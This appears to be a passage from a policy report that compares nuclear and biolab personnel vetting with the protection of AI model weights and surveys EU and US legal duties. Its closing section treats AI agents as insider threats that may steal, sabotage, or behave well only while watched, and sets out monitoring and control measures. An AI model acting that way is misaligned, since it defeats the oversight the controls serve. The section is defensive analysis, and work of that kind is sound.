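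The FBI's database check cannot replace the laboratory's own judgment. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher who died in 2008 without a trial, mailed the letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins kept his laboratory access until late 2007, years after the checks began, because a history of mental illness does not by itself disqualify anyone under them. In 2012, regulators added suitability assessments for access to the most dangerous agents.

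### What carries over to AI

| Feature | Nuclear facilities | Select agent laboratories | Use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who clears a person | The plant, with FBI records | The government, plus the laboratory for the most dangerous agents | Possible, but government checks need legal authority |
| Renewal | Checks every three or five years; vital-area list every 31 days | Approval at least every three years | Easy for a small group |
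| Reports from colleagues | Required, with training | Required for the most dangerous agents | Useful if inquiries are fair |
| Counting the asset | Detects missing material | Detects missing containers | Cannot detect a copy |
| Inspection | Federal inspectors | Federal inspectors, sometimes unannounced | Needs a regulator with enough skilled staff |

Of the nuclear controls, material accounting transfers worst to AI. Stealing plutonium leaves the site with less of it, but copying Northmere's model leaves the original file unchanged, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The nearest substitute is Northmere's audit of outgoing data. If the audit finds more outgoing data than expected, Northmere could follow the nuclear rule for alarms and halt transfers from the weights servers until it has explained the excess.

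Germs are a closer comparison to model weights than plutonium is, because a thief can grow a new culture from a trace and leave the vial in place. For this reason, the US National Research Council recommended in *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) controlling access to the stocks instead of counting vials. That advice suits weights well. People in laboratories also easily lose track of old copies. In 2014, staff found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland.

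Adopting the 31-day renewal would take Northmere less than two hours a month if each of the 20 people in tiers 4 and 5 took five minutes to review. Northmere could also copy the nuclear rules on how to treat people who are turned down.

Psychological tests are harder to justify. Nuclear plants give them because a federal rule requires it, but an AI company that did so voluntarily could break disability law. Sharing records of people refused access would stop someone dismissed for theft from moving to a competitor, but so few companies build leading models that one mistaken entry could end a career. Developers should not share these records without a legal basis and an independent appeals process.

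Select agent laboratories offer a working precedent for government help with vetting. A private employer there submits a name, an agency searches records that the employer cannot see, and the employer receives a decision. Congress had to pass a law to create that system. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on partnerships with AI companies, allows help with vetting but does not set up an equivalent system.

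### Current legal duties

AI law has much less specific personnel requirements than nuclear or laboratory law. The EU AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems, such as tools for selecting recruits, to assign human overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Overseers must be able to disregard the system's output or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. The Act does not require background checks on overseers, so a competent but corrupt person could qualify.

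These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Organizations should check which date now applies to their systems.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more direct about vetting. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act's duties for such models. Those duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The code's security rules cover models that pose systemic risk and call for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. Signatories must also keep a register of the devices that store the weights and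 give access only to the people and software that need it. They may instead use other measures that achieve the same goals.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, but it does not specify whom they must vet. Developers must report a theft of weights if it results in death or injury, so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone may go unreported. The EU code calls for signatories to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days.

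New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and both require developers to publish a framework that covers the security of weights. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Neither state sets a standard for background checks.

US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that participation is voluntary and that the order disclaims mandatory licensing. The order therefore creates no duty to vet staff. In August, roughly 100 organizations had access under the government's process, but officials had published no criteria for choosing them, and the White House said it would keep the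 framework secret. De Mooy argues for public criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. A government can publish its rules for access without revealing what its investigators know, as is already done for select agent laboratories and nuclear plants.

| Rule | Status on December 5, 2026 | Vetting of people | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Originally due August 2, 2026; delay proposed | Competence and training, no background check | Overseers can stop the system |
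| EU Code of Practice | In use; signing is voluntary | Background checks for access to unreleased weights | Only people and software that need it |
| California SB 53 | In force | No standard | Published account of how the developer secures weights |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No standard | Similar to California |
| Executive Order 14409 | Issued June 2026; framework secret | No duty | Voluntary government access before release |

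Mitch and colleagues outline a stricter regime for the United States. Congress would require high-risk developers to meet security standards, and a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect them, test their defenses and suspend their operations if necessary. They expect this regime to give the best protection against foreign states and to cost the industry the most. Weaker options include security requirements for companies that sell to the government and an industry-run certification program. Mitch and colleagues also suggest giving developers more access to government vetting programs, which could happen without a full licensing system.

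### Where access control stops working

Vetting customers protects a capability only while the developer controls it. Once someone publishes a model's weights, nobody can revoke access to them. If a published model matches a restricted one after eight months, a trusted access program kept the capability from most attackers for eight months at best. The EU code reflects this by ending its security duties for a model when the developer publishes the weights. It also exempts models that are less capable than one already available for download.

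People who pass vetting still make mistakes. In 2015, the US Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had sent live anthrax to almost 200 other laboratories over 12 years. Staff believed they had killed the bacteria before shipping them. An independent test of each batch might have caught the error, but checks on staff loyalty would not have. An AI developer likewise needs someone to test a safeguard after an engineer changes it, however trustworthy the engineer is. It could also adopt limits on working hours like those in the nuclear industry, so that no one approves a change after working all day and night.

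AI systems with their own access are a harder problem. An agent has no criminal record, family or debts to investigate, and the prospect of prison is unlikely to deter it. Copies of a model may also share the same flaw, so a second copy offers little protection against the first. But a developer can suspend every copy at once, and can test a model thousands of times before giving it access, which no employer can do with a person. De Mooy notes that current policies attach duties to individual models and largely miss the risks from agents that pass data and permissions to one another.

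*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending government insider-risk programs to AI models, because most existing definitions cover only people. Under the proposal, agencies would test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, block harmful actions, and add controls that hold even if it evades both the tests and the monitoring. They would also decide in advance what behavior disqualifies a model and how to revoke its access. Martin and Mercer suggest describing human and AI insiders by the same features, such as their level of access, how well they hide their actions and whether an outsider directs them. They find the criterion of "benign intentions" harder to apply to AI than integrity, competence or consistency. The EU code already lists theft and sabotage by models among insider threats and calls for measures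 against them. Because a model, like a disloyal custodian, may behave well only while someone is checking, agencies should apply least privilege even to one that passes every test.
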